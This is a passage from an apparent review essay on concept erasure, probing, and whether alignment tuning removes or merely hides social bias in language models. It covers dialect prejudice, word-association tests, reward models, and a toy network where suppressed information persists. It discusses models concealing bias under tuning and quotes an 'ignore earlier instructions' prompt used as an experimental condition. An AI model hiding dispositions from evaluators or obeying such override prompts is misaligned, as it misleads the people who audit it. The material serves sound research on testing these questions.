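In the hospital data that He and colleagues used, π₁ is 0.88 and π₀ is 0.11. Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without. Patients with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. One way to make these averages equal is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube. Patients with a pneumothorax then average 0.23 if they have a tube and 1 if they don't, so the score differs between treated and untreated patients with the same diagnosis. The score is also worse for detecting a pneumothorax, since 0.23 is close to the average of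 0 for patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

Nonlinear erasure does not avoid the conflict. He et al. proved that if a binary task and a binary attribute are associated, embeddings that are fully independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must have conditional leakage.

Conditional leakage is possible even without an association. In the four-point example, x₁ alone is independent of the class, but anyone who learns x₂ from another source can multiply the two to recover the class. If x₂ is the task label, many recipients of the data will have it. An eraser that keeps only x₁ would then pass any test that used only the erased data, but it would not hide the class from those recipients.

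### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To measure conditional leakage, they trained a classifier, the attacker, to detect tubes, gave it the diagnosis as an extra input, and compared only images with the same diagnosis.

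The table includes their own method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE). Unless otherwise noted, the tube results come from either a linear classifier or a neural network, whichever did better in validation.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
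| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings could still be used to predict tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common audits missed this. In one, the hospital trains a linear probe to find tubes in the erased data and checks that it does no better than chance. The probe scored exactly 0.5, but no other score was possible on the data used to fit LEACE. The other audit compares the attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis, who could reach an AUROC of 0.886. The attacker reached only 0.804 overall, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

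The comparison with the diagnosis fails because an attacker's overall score combines how well it ranks patients with different diagnoses and how well it ranks patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to tell from the embeddings, so the attacker ranked patients with different diagnoses less well. That lowered the overall score and concealed how well the attacker ranked patients with the same diagnosis.

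Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached only 0.606. Some of that 0.606 came from sampling error, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the images used to fit it and the attacker worked on others. To remove this error, He and colleagues also fitted LEACE directly on the embeddings to be released. A linear attacker then reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The leakage predicted by the proof therefore occurs, but in these data it is much smaller than the nonlinear leakage, which neither method is designed to prevent.

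The team also used CelebA, which has 202,599 face photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They formed 85 pairs of labels, with one label as the task and the other as the attribute to hide, and tested four image encoders. On new photographs after LEACE, linear attackers had average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, while neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Among photographs with the same task label, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original leakage, measured as AUROC minus 0.5.

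Most of these pairs were only weakly associated, and the results for all photographs differed from those for photographs with the same task label by only about 0.003 on average. The face photographs are therefore mainly evidence that linear erasure leaves nonlinear information in place. The evidence that audits of a whole population can mislead in practice comes from the X-rays, which involved only one pair of labels.

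### Erasing within each task label

TC-LEACE applies LEACE's method to a different target, the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute computed separately for images with and without a pneumothorax. It deletes the directions given by these two covariances, of which there are at most two. The result is a single linear edit that the hospital can apply to new images without knowing their diagnosis.

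TC-LEACE is designed to leave the association that the diagnosis implies. The linear detector scored 0.865 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.731 after LEACE, while conditional leakage stayed about the same. LEACE's larger loss of accuracy therefore gave no extra protection among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit of the whole population would still rank TC-LEACE as less private, because its overall AUROC for tubes is 0.857 and LEACE's is 0.804.

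TC-LEACE needs data labelled for both the task and the attribute, with enough examples of every combination. Few X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so one of the two directions in a 768-dimensional space was estimated from about 100 images. On the faces, the method reduced the loss of accuracy mainly in the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

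Erasing the wrong target can even increase leakage. He and colleagues tested an older technique for medical embeddings that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute, in this case a tube. This difference includes the part due to the diagnosis, so the subtraction depends on whether the patient has a tube. Afterwards, a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unedited embeddings, depending on the encoder.

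### Erasers fitted during training

All these methods edit the output of an encoder that has finished training. If training continues, the guarantee may no longer hold. LEACE removes the covariance between the vectors and the concept measured at fitting, and further training changes that covariance. For example, an eraser might delete the first coordinate because the encoder stored gender there. If gender helps with the task, training can then strengthen any weights that carry gender into the second coordinate, which the eraser doesn't change.

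Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* that an encoder that compresses images for transmission can learn to route private information around a fixed eraser. They therefore refit LEACE every five passes through the training data, separately for each task label, so that the eraser is updated as the encoder changes.

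They tested it on CelebA, with predicting smiling as the task and gender as the attribute to hide. Someone who knew only whether a person was smiling could guess that person's gender with 58.0% accuracy.

| Eraser | Accuracy on smiling | Neural network's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, after training | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| Refitted during training | 86.3% | about 55% |

Refitting preserved far more accuracy on the task with no loss of privacy. But it was compared with an eraser fitted after the encoder had stopped changing, so the experiment does not show an encoder routing information around an eraser. In another test, Eid and colleagues turned off every privacy component, including LEACE, and the neural network's accuracy on gender was 55.3%, the same as with the full system, so these compressed images apparently had little gender information left to protect. Mathematically,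 a fixed eraser's guarantee can lapse during training, but how often information returns this way is still unknown.

### Predictor, population and moment

A claim to have erased gender from a set of vectors must therefore specify which class of predictors fails, over which population, and at what point in the encoder's training the eraser was fitted. For LEACE and the biographies, the claim is that no linear predictor of gender beats a constant guess over the whole set used for fitting, with BERT's weights unchanged since then. It would need a new test for a neural network predictor, for biographies of nurses alone, or for BERT after further training.

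A guarantee that covers only linear functions can be enough for some uses. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to improve searches across languages. Documents in the same language tend to have similar embeddings, so a search that starts from a German summary of a court case may rank unrelated German texts above the French summary of the same case. The search ranks documents by the dot product of their embeddings with the query's, which is a linear function of the document embedding for any given query. After LEACE erases language, the German and French documents in the collection used for fitting have the same average score.

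In one multilingual test, the share of searches that put the right document first rose from 18% to 83% after erasure. Erasure did not reduce performance on standard benchmarks that the team had not used for fitting. A neural network might still identify the language of every document, but that would not affect the search, which uses only dot products.

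## The argument from debiased embeddings to alignment tuning

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and like a word embedding it picks up the stereotypes in that text. Its developers then train it further, on example answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. This second stage is alignment tuning. Afterwards, most models reject a sexist or racist statement when someone asks whether they agree with it. The history of debiased embeddings suggests an argument for not relying on that answer:

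1. Training lowers a measured sign of bias.
2. Bias can take forms that the sign does not measure.
3. A good score on the sign therefore does not show that training removed the bias.

The gender direction corresponds to explicit questions and to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

| | Word embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sign of bias | Component along the gender direction | Answers to explicit questions, benchmark scores |
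| What lowers it | Projection, or a penalty during training | Alignment tuning |
| Where else bias can appear | Neighbours, clusters, classifiers | Indirect tasks, decisions, internal vectors |

The argument is valid, but it does not show that tuning only hides prejudice. That claim also requires the premise that tuning leaves other forms of bias roughly unchanged. Most of this premise followed from the formula for hard debiasing, and the 2019 experiments later confirmed it. For alignment tuning, the evidence has to come from tests on tuned models.

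A good score also means more for a tuned model than for a debiased embedding. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero by arithmetic, so measuring zero afterwards adds no information. A tuned model has no such guarantee of answering an unfamiliar question well, so if it does, the training has generalised at least that far. The less the question resembles the training examples, the stronger the evidence of generalisation.

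### Information, use and attitude

Someone who says that a tuned model is still biased may mean that information about a group can be recovered from its internal vectors, that the model uses this information when it answers, or that it has an attitude towards the group. The embedding results support these three claims to very different degrees.

The experiments on debiased embeddings establish that gender was recoverable from the vectors. On whether other systems would use that information, Gonen and Goldberg wrote only that classifiers would have "ample opportunities to pick up on such cues". Later experiments on coreference and biographies did find systems using gender information, but other researchers had trained those systems on the vectors for a particular task. None of this work supports a conclusion about attitudes, because an embedding is a table of numbers that does nothing until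 another program reads it, so it has no disposition to favour anyone.

A language model acts on its own vectors, but not on everything they contain. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. They tested the last layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for small networks that process nested brackets. Probes could recover three properties of the nesting, but only one of them affected the networks' answers.

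A probe often finds a mixture of information that the model relies on for its answer and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the vectors of Google's Gemma 2 model when the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a fixed set of 16,384. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

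The team then removed features and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false". Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists switched 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe switched 6%, and removing 16 random ones switched 1%. Repeating the test on five samples gave averages of 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The probe had therefore picked up some features that the model uses and many that matter much less, and one could not tell from its accuracy which were which.

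An internal state must do more than affect a model's output to count as an attitude, such as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards that a state should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent when sentences are rephrased or combined, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. In earlier work, they had examined probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

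Three of the standards apply equally well to attitudes. Accuracy does not, because favouring a group is neither true nor false. A model with an attitude against a group should still disfavour it when the wording of a question changes and when the task changes from hiring to writing stories, and some internal state should contribute to both results.

Indirect tasks don't settle the matter either. In the word association test for language models, a model matches words with names from two social groups, and many researchers call the resulting associations implicit. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) gave this test to 40 Dutch speakers. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that arose in multicultural cities. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant matched every Straattaal word with a name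 that suggests a migration background and every standard Dutch word with the other name.

A pattern this consistent suggests that people noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. Psychologists use "implicit" to mean the opposite, an automatic response. Oldenhof and colleagues concluded that an indirect task can reveal an association without showing an implicit attitude, and they doubt that the distinction between automatic and deliberate thought applies to language models at all. Knowing who tends to use a word is also different from disliking those people.

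### Tuning can change any weight

Hard debiasing changes only one dimension of a neutral word's vector, so the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" was bound to remain. Alignment tuning can adjust weights throughout a network, so it could in principle remove the association itself, but we can't predict from the 2019 results whether it will.

There is evidence that alignment tuning changes a model's internal representations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines seven ways in which a cue in the prompt can sway a model's answer, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In five model families, a probe could find a direction for each bias, and changing that direction affected the answers. Alignment tuning had largely produced these directions, which makes it hard to maintain that tuning changes only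 a model's outward behavior. But the study concerns susceptibility to cues, not prejudice against groups, and it provides no evidence that tuning removes anything from the representations.

Being able to change every weight is also not enough to remove a bias. GN-GloVe learned all its vectors from scratch, but the gender groups remained because most of its training still rewarded vectors that reproduced the text's co-occurrence counts, including the stereotypes in them. What alignment tuning removes will similarly depend on what its examples and ratings reward. If raters see only answers to explicit questions, their ratings don't directly penalise a stereotype that affects how a model ranks CVs.

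### Knowing a stereotype in order to reject it

Debiasing aimed to remove all information about gender from the vector for "nurse". This goal would be wrong for a whole language model, because a model has to represent a stereotype to recognise it in a joke, explain why it is unfair or decline to write a job advertisement based on it. A probe could therefore find the stereotype even in a model that has learned to reject it.

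Removing the information may even do harm. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) replaced an aligned Llama 3 model's internal vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors from a text explicitly about race, and the share of stereotyped word associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This fits Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' 2016 objection to "fairness through blindness". They preferred a rule-following system, and an aligned model is closer to that than to a debiased embedding.

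This is the most serious objection to applying the 2019 method to language models, because it removes the reason for treating recoverable information as a failure. It does not affect the argument's conclusion about scores. A model might reject a stereotype when a question makes the stereotype obvious but still rely on it in other tasks, and tests of the model's behavior can detect this.

### Reading the property from the prompt

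Gonen and Goldberg's classifier received only one vector per word, so whatever it found was in that vector. The internal vectors of a language model also carry information about the prompt, because the model needs it to continue the text. A probe that detects gender in biographies may therefore have detected only the word "she" in the prompt.

Training a second classifier on the words alone is an easy way to measure the size of this problem. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) presents a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described.

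| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word counts only, no language model | 54.6% |
| Probe on the model's initial word vectors | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

Compared with shuffled labels, the probe seems to have found 53 points' worth of information. Compared with word counts, the model's processing added nine.

For some properties, a probe on a model's vectors can add almost nothing to what the words already reveal. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers that saw only the words detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on the words of the model's responses scored within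 0.01 to 0.03 of a probe on its vectors for Gemma 3, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1.

Confounds of this kind can be impossible to remove afterwards. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B questions that called for three types of reasoning. A probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. After they subtracted everything a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They concluded that the probe had detected only the format.

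That conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so subtracting the effect of the dataset makes the average vectors of the three types nearly equal. The theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear classifier can't tell the types apart when their averages are equal, whatever else the vectors contain. The experiment shows that this design can't separate reasoning from format. Studies of prejudice have the same problem if their prompts about two groups also differ in topic or style.

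### When a probe fails

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model has lost information. The probe may be linear while the information is encoded nonlinearly, it may have too few examples to learn from, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of looking in the wrong place, using a network that counts objects in images. In the network's middle layers, a probe could recover the count only poorly from the vector of an image patch that contained an object, yet changing such vectors changed the network's answer. Each patch probably held information about its own object, and the network added up the total later. In the final layers, a probe could easily recover the count from patches that no longer affected the answer.

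A prejudice could be spread across a prompt in the same way. One word might hint at a person's background and another at the job, and the model might combine the two hints only when it writes its answer.

### A toy network with a known answer

In a large model, nobody knows in advance whether a bias is gone or only silent. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough to tell. It takes 16 numbers x, each giving the strength of one feature, compresses them into four hidden numbers h, and tries to rebuild the original 16:

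h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

E is the encoder, U is the decoder, and b is a list of constants called biases (unrelated to social bias). ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in about a tenth of the inputs. After the network learned the task, the team trained it to keep one output, B, close to zero while still outputting the other features. This resembles tuning a model not to express one association.

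They first kept the encoder fixed and trained only the decoder and biases. Across 100 networks, this reduced the average AUROC for detecting B from its output to 0.505. They then restored one number, B's bias, to its value before suppression, and the AUROC rose to 0.815.

For example, suppose the decoder's sum for B is 0.5 when the feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of 0, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.1. If suppression lowers the bias to −0.6, both sums become negative and both outputs are 0. Every comparison between an input with B and one without it is then a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. The sums still differ before the bias is added, so restoring the bias makes the outputs differ again.

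The recovery was only partial, since the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. To check that the intervention had recovered B in particular, the team compared it with a deliberately poor alternative that replaced the suppressed sum with its absolute value. The alternative also made the output larger, but its AUROC was 0.159 because the output rose more when B was absent. An intervention that gets a tuned model to say prejudiced things needs the same check, since it may have made the model say such things about everyone.

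The fixed encoder preserves information by construction, just as projection preserves it in the 299 dimensions it doesn't change. The case where the encoder can also change is more interesting for alignment tuning. The team compared fixed and changeable encoders in a separate set of 30 networks.

| AUROC for detecting B | Encoder fixed | Encoder also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output after restoring the bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
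| Linear probe on the hidden numbers | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Probe made of decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| The same probe, with a little noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

When the encoder could change, restoring the bias no longer worked, and the linear probe did barely better than guessing. The length of B's vector in the encoder had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023. A more flexible probe still detected traces, but they were so faint that noise equal to 10% of the original signal hid them.

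The outputs alone did not show whether training had removed the information or only hidden it. In another 30 networks, which had learned their own encoders, the suppressed output had an AUROC of 0.540 when the encoder stayed fixed and 0.546 when it changed. After the team restored the bias, the AUROC rose to 0.658 with the fixed encoder but fell to 0.519 with the changed one. These results support the argument's conclusion that a good score does not show removal, but they count against any general rule that training can only hide information.

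What weakened B was mostly not the penalty on its output. When the team unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's vector shrank to 0.0025, but when they trained only B's output it stayed at 0.176. Samanta and colleagues explain this with a formula for the average error of the other outputs:

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

Here v is B's vector in the encoder, σ² is the variance of B, n is 16, and H measures how strongly each direction in the hidden layer affects the other outputs. The last term is never negative, so B only adds noise to the other outputs, and training reduces that noise by shrinking v.

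The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed, but gender in real text is far from independent. The gender associations of occupation words closely match the proportions of men and women in each job, so keeping them helps a model predict text. The team notes that when features are correlated, training on the other outputs can reward part of what B contributes. The pressure that nearly erased B in the toy network could then preserve a stereotype. The team does not claim that language models behave like their network.

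### Controls for probe claims

A claim that a probe has found a bias in a tuned model, or that the bias is gone, needs several checks.

1. Compare the probe with simpler guesses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside a model only if it beats both the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt.

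2. Check that the probe has not memorised its examples. When Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran their random-label test on parts of speech, a small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the score on random labels also depends on the vectors, since it fell sharply when the vectors came from an untrained model. Testing on words that were absent from the probe's training, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does, avoids this difficulty.

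3. Run the same probe on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, a network with random weights did as well as a trained one once it had about 100 hidden units.

4. Test the probe under new conditions, such as negated sentences, other topics or another style of writing. A probe that has learned a quirk of its dataset will usually fail there.

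5. After an erasure, train a new probe, and try a nonlinear one as well. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe had used, and a new probe regained the original accuracy in every case.

6. To show that the model uses the information, remove it and measure the change in behaviour, then remove equally many random directions for comparison. When Jiang applied INLP to two pretrained models, they lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, against less than 3% for random directions.

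## 2024 to 2026: tests on aligned language models

Most tests of tuned language models measure only behaviour. A few also analyse internal vectors, or compare a tuned model with its base model, the same network after pretraining but before tuning.

### Dialect prejudice

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. They gave the models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. For 2,019 of the tweets, they had a translation with the same meaning. They asked each model what a person who writes like this tends to be, and compared the probabilities it gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two dialects.

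GPT-4's answers differed when it was asked about African Americans and about speakers of African American English. Its top five adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Dialect also affected verdicts in imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

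Ten of the 12 models had no training on human feedback, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of tuning. To examine that effect, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on people's ratings. Favourability scores range from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans: stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | < 0.05 |
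| Asked about African Americans: favourability | −0.221 | 1.047 | < 0.001 |
| Judging by dialect: stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Judging by dialect: favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

The direct measure improved greatly while the indirect one showed no clear change, as one would expect from the history of word embeddings. But each test compared only 18 scores, so it could have missed a moderate change. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were also separate products that may have differed in more than human feedback.

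Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models to "superficially conceal" their racism. This holds only if the answers about African Americans and the answers about their dialect come from the same underlying prejudice. Yet the researchers also call dialect prejudice "a fundamentally different kind of bias" and point out that developers had taken no measures against it. If the two are separate, the training may have removed one without affecting the other, rather than concealing anything.

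### Word associations

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, turned the Implicit Association Test into a written prompt. The prompt gives a model two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and asks it to write one label after each word. The score is

bias = (share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

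In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" after five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", it wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found bias in the word lists on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on the usual benchmarks. For example, when a BBQ question did not give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. The team also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across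 all the decisions, the bias was weaker than in the word lists, and the models refused about 20% of the prompts.

The size of a word-list score is hard to interpret. A model may simply sort the words into two categories, as the Dutch speakers did in Oldenhof and colleagues' test, and it will then score 1 or −1 however weak its association is. This may be why larger models, which should be better at spotting the categories, had higher scores. The direction of the score is more informative, since a model with no association should sort the words in the stereotypical order only half the time.

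Later studies suggest that the gap between direct and indirect tests is common but not universal. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a group with questions that only hint at it through typical characteristics. In ambiguous questions, all eight open-weight models were more biased when the question only hinted at the group, with a median difference of 0.25, but three closed models scored nearly the same on both versions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran Bai's test with models that reason before answering and found that reasoning lowers the bias in some cases.

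Models that show more bias in direct tests also tend to show more in indirect ones. When Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, they found that bias in the indirect word test correlated with bias in direct ratings across models. The correlation was 0.67 when the word test named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds, and weaker but still significant when it didn't. If tuning simply moved bias from direct answers to indirect ones, we would not expect this correlation.

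Bai's study included no base models, so its results show that a model can pass one test and fail another, but not that tuning caused the difference.

### Seven tasks and nine kinds of bias

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, compared the widest range of tasks. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, caste, accent and nationality. The seven tasks ranged from explicit decisions, such as whether a Brahmin or a Chamar person should lead a temple committee, to filling in a blank or continuing a story. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model chose the stereotypical option, so 0.5 means no preference.

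| Models and task | Refused | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, explicit decisions | 16.1% | 0.980 |
| All seven, sentence completion | 9.7% | 0.815 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, explicit decisions | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sentence completion | 1.6% | 0.574 |

Even counting every refusal as unbiased, GPT-5.4-mini gave a stereotypical answer to about 77% of the explicit decisions and 56% of the implicit sentence completions. This is the opposite of the pattern Kumar and colleagues describe in their summary, in which models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Their summary fits a second explicit task better, in which models judged how plausible two scenarios were. The average score on that task was 0.537, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.156.

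The study is good evidence that no single task can measure a model's bias. However, the word "redirected" in its title implies a comparison with the models before tuning, which the study didn't make. Kumar and colleagues instead treated Grok 4.1 as a less aligned model, because it rarely refused and had high scores on every task. But Grok also differs from the other models in its pretraining, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

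The models refused 8.7% of the time when a blank called for a negative description of a caste, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% when it called for a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model that refuses to call a Chamar person polluted but calls a Brahmin pure still expresses the same hierarchy. The models' tuning seems to have covered negative stereotypes more thoroughly than positive ones.

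Reward models, the networks that score possible answers in place of human raters during tuning, show a similar pattern. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models give higher scores to sentences that go against stereotypes of race and religion, but also to sentences that follow stereotypes of gender and professions. These opposite biases can cancel out, giving an average near zero. Across 24 models, higher scores on a standard benchmark correlated with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (0.56) but not of gender stereotypes (−0.37). Tuning with such a model could weaken one prejudice and strengthen another.

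### Why behaviour is not enough

If a tuned model rejects a stereotype when asked about it but reproduces it in a word list, it may have kept the association from pretraining and learned not to state it. It may instead have had two associations, one with a group's name and another with its dialect, and tuning removed only the first. Or tuning may have changed how the model interprets the words in the list. All three would produce the same scores. Good scores on every test would also be ambiguous, because in the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, the suppressed output looked the same whether or not the network still contained the information.

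*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that tuning partly reduced bias, but that the biases of the base and tuned models had a correlation above 0.98. It concludes that tuning does not substantially change a model's biases. The correlation shows that the pattern of biases survived tuning, but it doesn't establish that broader conclusion, because it would be 1 even if tuning had halved every bias.

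*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) separates how often models choose women overall from how much that choice varies by occupation. Models wrote about an invented person with a given occupation and education, and chose the person's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that they chose a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model makes 10% of mechanics and 90% of nurses women. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises those shares to 26% and 97%, so nurses are still far more likely than mechanics to be women. The study also found that occupational stereotypes persisted after training.

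Two models with the same scores can differ in how easily an old preference returns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by training a base Llama 3.1 model to answer survey questions as most Republicans or most Democrats do, then training it again, sometimes towards the other party. For models that gave mostly Democratic answers after both stages, the table shows how many of those answers became Republican when the team tried to reverse them.

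| Attempt to reverse the answers | First trained to be Democratic | First trained to be Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ignore earlier instructions and answer as a Republican | 14% | 2% |
| Shrinking the weight changes from the last stage | 1% | 59% |
| Further training on Republican answers | 26% | 37% |

Shrinking the last stage's changes partly undoes the training that had reversed the preference, so the 59% is not surprising. The effect of further training is better evidence that traces of the first preference remained. After three stages instead of two, further training reversed 83% of the answers in models that had started out Republican and 28% in those that had started out Democratic. Prompts did not bring the old preference back, so an auditor who could only write prompts would have judged the converted models more stable.

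Whether a preference could be removed depended on the training method. A second round of training on example answers brought every model close to neutral when the examples were about evenly balanced, whatever the model had learned before. Training on pairs of better and worse answers with the same balance changed the models' preferences little. These preferences were measured in survey answers, and scores on benchmarks of social prejudice did not consistently change with them, so prejudice may behave differently.

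*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models trained to imitate larger tuned models returned to levels of bias that had been suppressed in those models. The smaller models start from their own pretrained weights and may have kept their bias from pretraining, so this result doesn't show that the bias was hidden in the larger models.

### Equal decisions, different vectors

Several studies have examined the internal representations of tuned models whose answers seem fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved both groups equally often, but the average difference between its internal vectors for the two groups grew with each layer up to the second-last.

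Some difference is unavoidable, since the model has to represent the name it has read. To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the vectors. At some layers this reversed nearly all the decisions. In Gemma, pushing applications with white names towards the Black average had a strong effect, and the reverse had little. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, pushing applications with Black names towards the white average had the much stronger effect.

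The tested strengths ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference. Adding the difference once would move a typical application with a white name to the position of the same application with a Black name, and the equal approval rates show that a change of that size does not affect the decision. The experiment therefore shows that an exaggerated racial signal can change decisions, which matters if someone tampers with the model, but it is not evidence that the model uses the signal in normal operation.

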